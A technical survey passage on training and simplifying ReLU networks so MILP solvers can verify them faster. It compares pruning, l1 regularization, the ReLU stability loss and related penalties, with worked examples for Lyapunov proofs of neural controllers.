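If the number of binary variables matters most, removing neurons should help more than removing the same share of weights. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on classifiers of digits and clothing. To prune weights, they set the smallest ones to zero and fine-tuned the network. To prune neurons, they trained the network with an l1 penalty on a scale factor for each neuron, removed the neurons with the smallest factors, and then fine-tuned it.

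One of their digit classifiers had 112 hidden neurons and about 53,000 weights. Given ten minutes per image, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues solved none of 20 problems for the original network, 5 after weight pruning had removed 90% of the weights, and 16 after neuron pruning had reduced the network to 27 neurons. The neuron-pruned network had more weights left than the weight-pruned one (9,624 against 5,290), but it was probably easier to verify because its programs had less than a quarter as many integer variables, according to the solver's logs. It was also less accurate, at 95.1% against 98.2%. Pruning to 55 neurons instead kept accuracy at 97.5%, and the verifier solved 15 problems.

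Guidotti and colleagues also tested a verifier that only computes bounds and never branches, and there weight pruning gave the larger speedup. The verifier took 2.12 seconds per image for the original digit classifier, 0.40 seconds after neuron pruning and 0.23 seconds after weight pruning. Without branching, the time depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic, and the weight-pruned network needed less.

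These results fit with those of Xiao and colleagues, who nearly halved their solve times by zeroing small weights after l1 regularization had already removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. If a network still has too many binary variables for the solver to finish, solving each linear program faster makes little difference.

Heavy pruning also caused numerical failures. On some of the sparsest networks, the MILP verifier returned invalid numbers, and its developers confirmed that these networks' matrices caused trouble for the underlying solver. Another verifier, Marabou, sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed. Guidotti and colleagues suspected numerical instability and counted these runs as timeouts. In a Lyapunov check, a false answer of this kind would look like a proof, so a suspiciously quick proof on a very sparse network is worth checking with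 another solver.

### How strong the penalty should be

Plate and colleagues measured how l1 regularization affects surrogate models, varying its strength over a wide range. They trained 1,080 networks, with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, to approximate three standard test functions of two variables. Some networks used ordinary ReLU neurons, and others used clipped ones, whose output is capped at 2 or 5. The solver had 300 seconds to find the input that minimizes the network's output. This task is closer to a Lyapunov check than image classification is, because the solver searches a whole box of inputs for an extreme value.

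The table compares the regularized networks with otherwise identical ones trained without the penalty, for which the solver finished 151 of 360 problems.

| λ | Problems solved, of 360 | Width of the bounds | Gain in stable neurons | Linear pieces | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 287 | × 0.261 | 21 points | × 0.996 | × 0.280 |
| 0.000001 | 326 | × 0.133 | 15 points | × 1.089 | × 0.208 |
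| 0.00001 | 352 | × 0.052 | 12 points | × 0.817 | × 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 358 | × 0.024 | 22 points | × 0.463 | × 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 349 | × 0.009 | 38 points | × 0.283 | × 0.028 |

The time ratios cover only problems that the solver finished for both networks. They exclude problems that became solvable only with regularization, so they probably understate its benefit.

Plate and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty gives more stable neurons. This holds for the strongest settings, but the averages fall before they rise as the penalty increases. Between the first and third rows, the gain in stable neurons shrinks from 21 to 12 percentage points, but the solve time still falls by more than half. The number of linear pieces changes too little to explain the speedup. The bounds become five times narrower, so tighter relaxations are the more likely cause.

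Large values of λ made the networks less accurate, especially on Ackley's function, which has many small bumps. Small values barely reduced accuracy, and moderate ones sometimes improved it on new data. With 50 neurons per layer, the solver could not finish any unregularized network with more than four layers, while moderate regularization made nearly all of them solvable. The best λ depends on the scale of the rest of the loss, so it doesn't carry over from one task to another. Xiao and colleagues searched for the largest λ that leaves performance intact, and the same search is easy to use for a controller.

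Some training methods, such as dropout, do the opposite. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them, which encourages redundancy. With 10% dropout, networks had about four times as many linear pieces, a share of stable neurons 20 percentage points lower, and solve times nearly six times as long.

Clipping the neurons narrowed the bounds by about half, but each clipped neuron needs two binary variables, and the solve time fell by only 7% with a cap of 2 and 3% with a cap of 5.

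### Improving a network after training

When an existing network can't be retrained, the safest improvement is to leave it unchanged and compute better bounds. When Plate and colleagues replaced interval arithmetic with linear programs, the bounds became about half as wide, the share of neurons counted as stable rose by 5.5 percentage points, and the solve time fell by 43%. The number of problems solved within the limit rose only from 911 to 912 of 1,080.

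Rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions also keeps the function the same. Plate and colleagues chose the scaling factors that minimize the sum of absolute weights and constants. This problem is convex in the factors' logarithms, so a solver can reliably find the best solution. The bound widths fell to 0.39 of their original values, but the solve time fell only to 0.936 of its original value. This is roughly as expected, since rescaling leaves the relaxation as loose as before.

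Some of the narrowing of the bounds in the previous table probably also had no effect on the relaxation, because an l1 penalty favors well-scaled weights. But at λ = 0.00001 the bounds shrank to 5.2% of their original width, far more than rescaling achieved.

Rescaling followed by bound tightening reduced the solve time to 0.467. The improvement over 0.57 may not come from rescaling, because the two figures cover different networks. The 0.57 figure includes clipped neurons, whose bounds benefit less from tightening. Plate and colleagues note that a few exceptional cases may account for the 0.467.

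Larger gains require changing the function. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* presents a method that runs thousands of sample inputs through the trained network and then simplifies it in three steps:

1. If a neuron is active on at most 10% of the samples, lower its constant until it is inactive on all of them, and delete it. Skip the neuron if this would require too large a shift.
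2. If two neurons in a layer have nearly proportional outputs, apart from a constant, and switch together on nearly all samples, delete one and let a multiple of the other replace it.
3. If a neuron is active on at least 90% of the samples, raise its constant until it is active on all of them, and fix its binary variable at 1.

After each change, the method adjusts the constants in the next layer to cancel the average error.

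Simplifying the network reduced solve times for networks trained without l1 regularization. For one test function and networks with five layers of 25 neurons, the average solve time fell from 147 to 49 seconds, and from 49 to 20 seconds when both versions used tightened bounds. For networks trained with l1 regularization, the solve time was 10.2 seconds before simplification and 10.4 after. With tightened bounds it fell from 3.3 to 1.6 seconds, but simplifying the network took about 2.5 seconds, so the total time was nearly the same.

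For the original networks in this experiment, l1 regularization alone cut the solve time from 147 to 10 seconds with no loss of accuracy, even though the regularized networks had more linear pieces (about 8,600 against 6,700). For larger networks that model biomass gasification, with eight layers of 30 neurons, the solver finished none of five unregularized problems within two hours. Simplifying those networks and solving the problems took about two and a half minutes per problem. For networks trained with l1 regularization from the start, it took 19 seconds.

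Plain neuron pruning did worse. When the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights were removed from the l1-trained networks and the rest were briefly fine-tuned, the average solve time rose from 10 to 25 seconds. The pruned networks were also much less accurate. A smaller network isn't always faster to verify, and fine-tuning may have undone some of the l1 penalty's effect.

The largest test was a model with three networks for planning an aviation fuel plant. Shifting constants and merging neurons cut solve times by 40% to 50%, and the best solutions changed by less than 1%. However, two problems no longer had any solution, probably because the predicted fractions of a mixture must add up to one, which small errors in the simplified network can make impossible.

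Step 3 needs more care in a proof than in this kind of optimization. Under the big-M encoding, fixing a neuron's binary variable at 1 forces its input to be zero or positive. If the input is negative at some state that the samples missed, the program excludes that state and the solver never checks it. For a valid Lyapunov proof, one would have to encode the neuron as y = z and run the controller that way too.

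### Proving a large controller safe with a smaller one

A simplified network can also be used only in the proof, while the original still controls the system. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, did this for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The original controller had five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and for the proof they replaced it with a network that had two layers of 5.

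The method depends on a guaranteed error bound, ρ, on the difference between the two controllers' outputs. To find it, Xiang and Shao combine the controllers into one network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts one output from the other. If the smaller controller has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. The bound ρ is the combined network's largest output over all inputs in a given set, and it was 1.0234 in the example.

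They then computed every state the cars could reach in the 3 seconds after the lead car brakes. At each of 300 time steps, they calculated the possible outputs of the small controller and enlarged that set to allow for the error. The enlarged set is supposed to contain everything the original controller could do, so if no reachable state is unsafe, the original controller is safe. The computation took 1.1 seconds, compared with 12.4 seconds for the original controller.

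The published formula has a mistake, though. It enlarges the small controller's output set by ρ/2, but the paper's definition of ρ requires enlarging it by ρ. For example, if the original controller always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ρ is 1, and enlarging the small controller's output by 1/2 doesn't reach 1. Correcting this should hardly affect the timing, but it enlarges the set of reachable states, so the safety result would need to be checked again.

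The speedup may also be smaller for a Lyapunov check. Computing ρ still requires analyzing the original controller. Xiang and Shao could reuse one ρ for 300 steps, but a Lyapunov check considers only one step, and a train-and-verify loop that changes the controller would need a new ρ every round. However, computing ρ doesn't involve the dynamics or V, so it could be much easier than solving the full decrease program.

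A more basic difficulty is that a constant bound on the controller's error can't prove convergence to the equilibrium, because the decrease in V vanishes there and the bound doesn't. For example, in the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) with V(x) = |x|, if we know the controller's output only to within 0.1, the next state can be as large as 0.5|x| + 0.1 in size. This is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.2, so we can prove that the state gets close to zero, but not that it converges to zero. A bound proportional to the state would solve the problem. In this example, an error of at most 0.4|x| would still guarantee that V falls by at least 10% per step.

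Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, delete neurons whose outputs stay within a narrow range for all the inputs in question. To account for the error, they replace the next layer's constants with intervals that cover everything the deleted neurons could have contributed. Any property they prove for the reduced network therefore holds for the original too. They report that the method can cut the number of neurons to a fraction of the original, and the verification time to a similar degree.

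The method benefits from small input sets, such as slightly altered versions of one image, because many neurons' outputs hardly vary across them. A controller's neurons vary much more over a whole verified region, so fewer are likely to qualify. Dividing the region into cells would help, but each cell would need its own reduced network.

### Why a pruned controller needs a new proof

If the pruned controller will run the system, it needs its own proof, because a proof for the original doesn't cover it. Good average performance on samples isn't a substitute, since a neuron that rarely switches on may be essential when it does.

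Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 10·ReLU(x(t) − 0.9) + u(t), where the ReLU term pushes the state away from zero when it is above 0.9. The controller u = −0.7x − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) cancels this term, so the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t). On the interval from −1 to 1, the controller's ReLU neuron is active for only 5% of states, so a 10% activity threshold would remove it. The controller's output would stay the same for the other 95% of states, but the state 1 would move to 1.5 instead of 0.5, and every state above about 0.95 would move away from zero.

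Pruning can also shift the equilibrium. If it adds 0.01 to the controller's output everywhere, the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.01, which settles at 0.02. Zero is no longer an equilibrium, so no V can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions there. One way to prevent this is to subtract the network's output at zero from its output everywhere, as Dai and colleagues do for V, and to recompute that constant after pruning.

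It therefore makes sense to prune before the final verification. In a train-and-verify loop, the pruned weights also need to stay at zero, or the next round of gradient descent will make them nonzero again.

The proof for a compressed network can reuse part of the proof for the original. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this by saving information from the original proof. Whenever the solver finds that some combination of active and inactive neurons can't lead to a counterexample, the method reduces that combination to the smallest set of neurons whose states already rule one out. It then checks which of these sets still rule out a counterexample in the compressed network, and the solver can skip every combination that contains one of them. Li and Li report that many of the sets carried over and that verification became significantly faster, both for digit classifiers and for networks from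 an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. They used a solver for logical formulas instead of a MILP solver, and they did not test Lyapunov conditions.

Removing provably stable neurons is the only kind of pruning that needs no new proof. If the bounds show that a ReLU neuron is always inactive, deleting it changes nothing. If every neuron in a layer is always active, the layer is linear and can be merged with the next. With weights W₁ and constants b₁ in the first layer and W₂ and b₂ in the second, the merged layer has weights W₂W₁ and constants W₂b₁ + b₂.

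However, the bounds must be proven and must cover every state where the network will be used. Bounds over B are enough for the controller, but a neuron in V must also be stable at every possible next state, including those outside B.

Exact removal of stable neurons brings only a small speedup, since the MILP already has no binary variables for them. Merging layers can even make the program denser, because the product of two sparse matrices often has more nonzero entries than the two matrices combined.

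## Regularizers that stop neurons switching

Weight sparsity makes neurons stable only as a side effect, by narrowing the bounds on their inputs. A penalty can also act on the bounds directly. The best-known penalty of this kind is the ReLU stability (RS) loss, which Xiao and colleagues applied on top of l1 regularization and pruning. It made the solver another 4 to 13 times faster on digit classifiers and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On photographs the speedup was only 1.6 to 3.7 times, and accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

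### From a sign test to a loss

A neuron is stable if its bounds l and u have the same sign. If neither bound is zero, the product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one. The natural penalty to minimize is therefore −sign(u)·sign(l), but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to make neurons stable.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation:

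F = −tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero. If both bounds are far from zero on the same side, u·l is large and positive, and F is close to −1. If they are far from zero on opposite sides, F is close to 1. A barely stable neuron, with one bound at zero, has F = −0.76. The added 1 moves the steepest point of the curve from u·l = 0 to u·l = −1, where the neuron is still unstable.

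The gradient is:

- ∂F/∂l = −u·sech²(1 + u·l)
- ∂F/∂u = −l·sech²(1 + u·l)

Here sech²(a) equals 1 − tanh²(a), which is 1 at a = 0 and falls quickly towards zero on both sides. For an unstable neuron, gradient descent raises l and lowers u, so both bounds move towards zero. The push on each bound is proportional to the size of the other. With bounds of −1.9 and 0.1, the loss pushes u down 19 times as hard as it pushes l up, which makes sense because u is much closer to zero.

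A neuron's constant b shifts both bounds by the same amount, so the regularizer's gradient with respect to b is the sum of its gradients with respect to u and l, −(u + l)·sech²(1 + u·l). Gradient descent raises b when the midpoint of the bounds is positive, which moves the neuron towards being always active, and lowers b when the midpoint is negative, which moves it towards being always inactive. If the bounds are symmetric about zero, this gradient is zero.

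### One training step

With the RS loss, a training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of inputs and compute l and u for every neuron over that set. Xiao and colleagues use the box of allowed changes around each training image.
2. Compute F for each neuron and add up the results.
3. Multiply the sum by a constant weight and add it to the task loss and the l1 penalty.
4. Backpropagate the total to find how each network weight affects it.
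5. Move every network weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 4 works because interval arithmetic uses only multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, which standard training software can differentiate. A neuron's bounds depend on all the layers before it, so the penalty on a neuron in a late layer also adjusts the weights in earlier layers.

The weight in step 3 sets the balance between accuracy and speed. Xiao and colleagues searched for suitable values and found 0.0001 or 0.00012 for digits, and 0.001 or 0.002 for photographs.

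### The loss on a small controller

Take the control law −0.7x on the interval from −1 to 1, written as before with two neurons, and suppose that training has added a small third term:

−0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 0.9)

All three neurons are unstable, but they don't have to be. The expression −0.7·(ReLU(x + 1.5) − 1.5) can replace the first two, and it equals −0.7x on this interval because its only neuron is always active. The third neuron becomes always inactive if its constant moves from −0.9 to −1, which changes the control input by at most 0.01, at x = 1.

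| Neuron | l | u | u·l | F | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | unstable |
| ReLU(−x) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | unstable |
| ReLU(x + 1.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.978 | always active |
| ReLU(x − 0.9) | −1.9 | 0.1 | −0.19 | −0.670 | unstable |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | −0.762 | always inactive |

Gradient descent deals with the third neuron easily. If we write it as ReLU(wx + b), with w = 1 and b = −0.9, the gradient of F is 1.10 for w and 0.99 for b. One step of size 0.1 gives w = 0.89 and b = −1.00. The bounds are now −1.89 and −0.11, and the neuron is always inactive. (Real steps are much smaller, so this would take many of them.)

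The first two neurons are harder to stop switching. Their bounds are symmetric, so the gradient of F with respect to their constants is zero, and the same step only shrinks the magnitude of their weights from 1 to 0.8. F falls from 0 to −0.345, but both neurons still switch at x = 0. The step also weakens the control law to −0.56x, and training on the task loss will then raise the output weights from 0.7 towards 0.875.

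A small nonzero constant would break the symmetry, but the task loss would then penalize the change. If both constants rise to 0.1, both neurons are on between −0.1 and 0.1, and the control law is twice as steep there as it should be. The version with one stable neuron computes the right function, but training has to pass through worse controllers to reach it. Gradient descent may never do that, so it can be better to build the stable form in from the start.

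The stable form also behaves differently outside the interval. Below x = −1.5, its neuron switches off and the control input stays at 1.05. The system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) then diverges if it starts below −5.25, whereas the original law brings it back from any state.

### Which bounds to train with

Plain interval arithmetic, which Xiao and colleagues call "naive", does not account for neurons sharing inputs. Their improved version accounts for some of this sharing when neurons are always active. Such a neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so the improved version can substitute that function and cancel terms before computing any bounds.

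In their example, an input z between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons, ReLU(z + 2) and ReLU(−z + 2), and the next neuron adds their outputs. Both neurons are always active, so the sum is (z + 2) + (−z + 2), which is exactly 4. Naive interval arithmetic adds the two output ranges, 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, and puts the sum between 3 and 5.

In general, the method splits the next layer's weights W₂ into a part W_A that multiplies the outputs of always-active neurons and a part W_N for the rest. The always-active neurons contribute W_A(W₁x + b₁), or (W_A·W₁)x + W_A·b₁, which is bounded using the limits on x. For the other neurons, the method uses the limits on their outputs, as before. The same substitution can be repeated back through any number of layers.

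Stable neurons therefore have a second benefit for the small controller. With the two unstable neurons, even improved interval arithmetic only bounds the next state, 1.2x + u(t), between −1.9 and 1.9. If the stable neuron ReLU(x + 1.5) replaces them, the substitution gives 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, and the bounds are exactly −0.5 and 0.5. The neurons of V at the next state then get much tighter bounds.

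For digit classifiers with ε = 0.1, the two methods counted these average numbers of unstable neurons per image:

| Classifier | Verifier's count | Improved | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without RS loss | 278.2 | 290.5 (+4%) | 319.5 (+15%) |
| With RS loss | 101.0 | 105.4 (+4%) | 120.5 (+19%) |

Nearly all of the error was in the third and last hidden layer. There, improved interval arithmetic overcounted unstable neurons by 37% without the RS loss and 29% with it, while naive interval arithmetic gave more than twice the true count in both cases. Neither method misses an unstable neuron, but because both overcount, the loss also penalizes some neurons that are already stable.

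Computing the improved bounds requires multiplying whole matrices, which takes more memory and time. For photographs, Xiao and colleagues had to cut the number of images per training step from 128 to 16. On digits, the extra computation was worthwhile. With ε = 0.2, training with the RS loss and naive bounds left 217 unstable neurons, compared with 198 without the RS loss, and only cut the solve time from 9.4 to 8.5 seconds. Training with the improved bounds cut it to 1.1 seconds.

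On photographs the comparison is less clear. With ε = 2/255, the classifier trained on naive bounds was faster to verify than the one trained on improved bounds (6.3 against 13.5 seconds) but 3 points less accurate. With ε = 8/255, the classifier trained on naive bounds was slower by half but 6 points more accurate. Switching the bounds seems to have acted partly like changing the strength of the penalty.

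### What the RS loss added for image classifiers

The next table shows how adding the RS loss, with improved bounds, affected classifiers that already had all the simplifications for sparsity and rarely switching neurons. Each cell gives the value without the RS loss, then with it. Neuron counts and times are averages per image.

| Task | Unstable neurons | Solve time | Build and solve time | Test accuracy | Images proved robust |
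|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 16.0 → 5.5 s | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.6 → 94.3% |
| Digits, ε = 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 16.6 → 5.6 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.5 → 89.8% |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 16.9 → 7.1 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 78.0 → 80.7% |
| Photographs, ε = 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 88.2 → 66.1 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.5 → 45.9% |
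| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 156.2 → 61.2 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.1 → 20.3% |

The speedups that Xiao and colleagues report are for solving alone, excluding the time to build each program. With ε = 0.1, solving became 13 times faster, but the whole job became only 2.9 times faster. Across the five tasks, the whole job became 1.3 to 3 times faster.

Build time matters even more for larger networks. A digit classifier with six hidden layers, trained with the RS loss, took 157 seconds to build and 0.27 seconds to solve. Making more of its neurons stable could therefore cut solve time by at most 0.27 seconds. A train-and-verify loop repeats the build in every round, so total time is more relevant there than solve time alone.

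Timeouts also affect the comparison. With ε = 0.1, about 2.9% of images timed out without the RS loss, and almost none did with it. At 120 seconds each, these images account for more than half of the 6.43-second average. Among the images that finished, the average fell from about 3.1 to 0.4 seconds, a factor of seven.

A stronger penalty makes verification faster but the network less accurate. With a weight of 0.0005 instead of 0.00012, the digit classifier had 16% as many unstable neurons as without the RS loss, solving was 65 times faster, and accuracy was one point lower.

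On photographs with ε = 8/255, the verifier proved almost three times as many images robust, but the classifier lost 10 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The share of images on which it withstood a strong search for harmful changes also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%. The proofs became easier to find even though fewer images were truly robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a good classifier of photographs may need more unstable neurons. The same could be true of a controller whose output has to change sharply between nearby states.

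### Two weaknesses in the formula

Both of the following weaknesses are deductions from the formula for F, not results of an experiment.

The first is that the gradient vanishes for strongly unstable neurons, because tanh is nearly flat far from zero. The gradient with respect to each bound has magnitude 1 for a neuron with bounds of −1 and 1, 0.02 for bounds of −2 and 2, and about 0.0000014 for bounds of −3 and 3. The loss therefore does almost nothing to stabilize the neurons that loosen the relaxation most.

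This may not have mattered much in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, because the boxes around images were small and the l1 penalty kept the bounds narrow. They also enlarged the boxes gradually over the first half of training, mainly to help it converge, so many neurons probably started with narrow bounds and a useful gradient. A network that starts with wide bounds lacks this advantage.

The second weakness is that rescaling a neuron's input can lower F. If the incoming weights and constant shrink by a factor of 10 and the outgoing weights grow by the same factor, bounds of −1 and 1 become −0.1 and 0.1, and F falls from 0 to −0.757. That is almost as low as the −0.762 of a neuron that has just become stable, but the rescaled neuron still needs its binary variable and its relaxation is no tighter.

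An l1 penalty discourages this trick because it grows with the outgoing weights, but it may be too weak to prevent it. Suppose a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 0.7. Halving the first and doubling the second adds 0.2 to the sum of absolute weights. With the settings Xiao and colleagues used for digits at ε = 0.1, this raises the l1 penalty by 0.000004 and lowers the RS loss by 0.000076. Rescaling by a factor of 10 would raise the penalty slightly more than it lowers the RS loss.

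The RS loss clearly did more than rescale the digit classifiers, since the verifier's count of unstable neurons fell by 64% at ε = 0.1. But a falling loss doesn't prove that neurons are becoming stable, so it is safer to also track the number of unstable neurons during training.

### Penalties with a better gradient

Tsay replaces F with a neuron's distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. The gradient pushes an unstable neuron's nearer bound towards zero with the same force however far away it is. This removes the first weakness, because a neuron with bounds of −3 and 4 gets as strong a push as one with bounds of −0.3 and 0.4.

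The second one remains, because dividing the bounds by 10 also divides the distance by 10. The penalty stops once a neuron is stable, while the RS loss keeps pushing the neuron's bounds further from zero. The extra margin can help if later training steps move the bounds again, but it can also distort the network for no benefit.

Tsay proposes two more penalties, which target the relaxation instead of the number of binary variables. One is the average width of the bounds, u − l. It accounts for how widths grow from layer to layer, whereas an l1 penalty treats a weight the same wherever it is in the network.

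The other penalty measures how loose the relaxation is. For a given training input, the network produces one output, but the relaxed program allows a range of outputs. A linear program finds the lowest (or highest) output in that range, and the penalty is its distance from the network's output. The gradient comes from the solver's dual variables, which measure how much the optimum changes when a constraint shifts. Solving this linear program for one input per training step can be enough. Rescaling a neuron can't lower this penalty, because it doesn't change the outputs the relaxation allows.

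Tsay's penalties cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude on test functions and a planning problem under uncertainty. However, this comparison is with networks trained without any regularization, and l1 regularization alone gives large speedups over that baseline. The RS results of Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, start from networks that already had l1 regularization.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) bases its penalty on the slope of the relaxation triangle's upper edge, u/(u − l). This slope is close to 1 for a neuron that is nearly always active and close to 0 for one that is nearly always inactive. The slope loss is meant to push the slope away from one half, towards 0 or 1. Dividing both bounds by 10 leaves the slope unchanged, so a network can't lower this loss by rescaling.

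They tested it together with linearity grafting, which replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions whose slope and constant can be adjusted in training. The original version of grafting selects neurons that are often unstable and have little effect on the output. Han and Kim instead select unstable neurons with wide bounds and large outgoing weights, because these add the most error to the relaxation. On photographs with ε = 2/255, the four combinations gave:

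| Neurons selected by | Loss | Unstable neurons | Verification time | Test accuracy | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | RS | 6.73% | 104.2 s | 77.0% | 41.3% |
| Original method | Slope | 4.60% | 76.0 s | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Han and Kim | RS | 5.83% | 38.0 s | 71.6% | 49.7% |
| Han and Kim | Slope | 2.94% | 26.5 s | 69.1% | 50.6% |

Switching from the RS loss to the slope loss cut verification time by 27% to 30% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The choice of neurons mattered more. With the RS loss, Han and Kim's selection cut the time by 64%, although the share of unstable neurons fell only from 6.73% to 5.83%. This suggests that verification time can depend more on which neurons are unstable than on how many are. Their selection also lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, so part of the speedup may come from a simpler network.

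On digits, the full method did worse than the original selection with the RS loss. It left only 0.25% of neurons unstable, compared with 5.05%, but verification took 14.3 seconds instead of 5.8 and proved 82% of images robust instead of 95%. The classifier had become much less robust, so many of the statements to be proved were false or nearly false. A Lyapunov check could run into the same problem if a penalty makes neurons stable but leaves V barely decreasing.

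### Estimating stability from samples

All the penalties so far need bounds or a relaxation at every training step. Comparing a neuron's behavior at a few nearby inputs takes less computation. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from a training input, uses gradient steps to find a nearby input at which the neurons behave as differently as possible, and penalizes the difference. Since the on/off state has no useful gradient, the method uses the cosine similarity between the two lists of neuron inputs in each layer, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. The penalty gives narrow layers more weight than wide ones.

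They trained digit classifiers with ε = 0.3 and checked them at several values of ε with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds and splits unstable neurons. For their largest classifier at ε = 0.2, the verifier proved 46.3% of images robust with their penalty and 1.5% with the RS loss. With their penalty, 68.7% of neurons were stable, compared with 4.3% with the RS loss. Test accuracy was about 99% for both. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved no images robust for either.

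The RS loss may not have been tested fairly here. One of the other classifiers, named after the RS experiments and apparently with the same architecture, had only 1.4% stable neurons at ε = 0.3 when trained with the RS loss, while the corresponding network of Xiao and colleagues had about 98%. Liu and colleagues may have left out the l1 penalty and pruning, or used a different weight for the loss. Very wide bounds could also explain the result, because they make the gradient of F vanish.

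Combining the two penalties worked much better than either alone. For the largest classifier at ε = 0.2, the share of images proved robust rose to 88.5%. The consistency penalty narrows the bounds, so if vanishing gradients were the problem, it could have brought the neurons back into the range where the RS loss works.

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, in *Training for Verification*, ran the broadest comparison. They combined three ways of making neurons stable with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, and tested all 18 combinations on three networks and three verifiers. One of the three was the RS loss. The other two change the network directly every few training steps:

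- Bias shaping ranks the unstable neurons by distance to stability and shifts the constants of the nearest few percent until one bound reaches zero. Moving the constant of ReLU(x − 0.9) to −1 is a step of this kind.
- Stable pruning ranks the unstable neurons by how far u is above zero and sets the weights and constants of the lowest few percent to zero. Later training can then repair the damage.

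Neither method depends on the gradient of F, so both still work when the bounds are wide. Bias shaping also can't be satisfied by rescaling alone, because it makes each selected neuron stable according to the estimated bounds.

The RS loss still did best on digit classifiers when Xu and colleagues allowed no drop in accuracy. It raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points in a network with two layers of 256 neurons, and by 55 points in one with six such layers. In a convolutional network for photographs, most neurons were already stable, and the best method, stable pruning, added only about one point.

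The largest speedup without a loss of accuracy was a factor of 14, for the RS loss with naive interval arithmetic on the two-layer classifier. Some combinations were more than 30 times faster but lost about one point of accuracy. These are the best results among many combinations, and the best combination changed with the network and the verifier, so a method chosen in advance would probably give a smaller speedup.

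More precise bounds did not reliably improve training. The best estimators were naive interval arithmetic, a symbolic version of it, and recording each neuron's inputs on the current batch of training data. The most precise estimator, which optimizes its linear bounds, made training with the RS loss more than five times slower and was impractical for the convolutional network. Estimating from samples can miss inputs at which a neuron switches, but this can't make a proof wrong, because the verifier computes its own bounds afterwards.

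### Making interval arithmetic more accurate

Another approach is to train networks for which even naive interval arithmetic gives good bounds. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues penalize negative weights so that most weights in a layer have the same sign. If all weights are positive, every neuron's value rises with every input, so the largest inputs give the largest value at every neuron and interval arithmetic is exact. On digits and photographs, a moderate penalty made verification much easier and slightly reduced accuracy and robustness, but beyond some point the reductions became unacceptably large.

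Lin and colleagues mention closed loops with neural controllers as a possible use, but the method fits only part of a Lyapunov check. It fits the control law −0.7x because the hidden weights can be positive and the output weight negative. But the next state is 1.2x − 0.7x, whose terms have opposite signs because the controller has to cancel the system's growth. The Lyapunov function V is a worse fit because it has to rise on both sides of the equilibrium. If all the weights in each of its layers had the same sign, V could only rise or only fall as a state variable increased.

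## Small networks and what they cost

Regularizers and pruning make a network of a given size easier to check, but another option is to start with a smaller network. Dai and colleagues used controllers with only 4 to 24 neurons, and one with 10 neurons stabilized a simulated drone from more starting states than a standard linear controller did. The solver also limited the size of the network that models the dynamics, and in their largest task this network was too inaccurate for the proof to apply to the original equations.

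### What width does and doesn't determine

A ReLU neuron needs at most one binary variable each time it appears in the program, so the width of a network caps the number of binary variables before training starts, which no penalty can guarantee. The actual number depends on how many neurons are unstable, so a larger network can need fewer binary variables than a smaller one. A network with 60 neurons, 5 of them unstable, has at most 32 on/off combinations to check, while one with 12 neurons, all unstable, can have 4,096. Tjeng and colleagues verified their classifier with 48,064 neurons faster than their classifier with 500.

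Width matters more in some verifiers than in others. Wu and colleagues compute interval bounds for all layers, take the largest magnitude M among them, and use −M and M as the bounds of every neuron. No neuron then counts as stable, so each one gets a binary variable, although the solver may remove some of these in preprocessing. With this encoding, a regularizer that makes neurons stable would probably help much less than a narrower network.

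The number of parameters is a poor measure of width. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that their controllers have 177 parameters. With two state variables and one control input, a network with one hidden layer of 44 neurons has 177 parameters, and so do networks with two layers of 11 or three layers of 8. Each controller could therefore add up to 44, 22 or 24 binary variables, depending on the layout.

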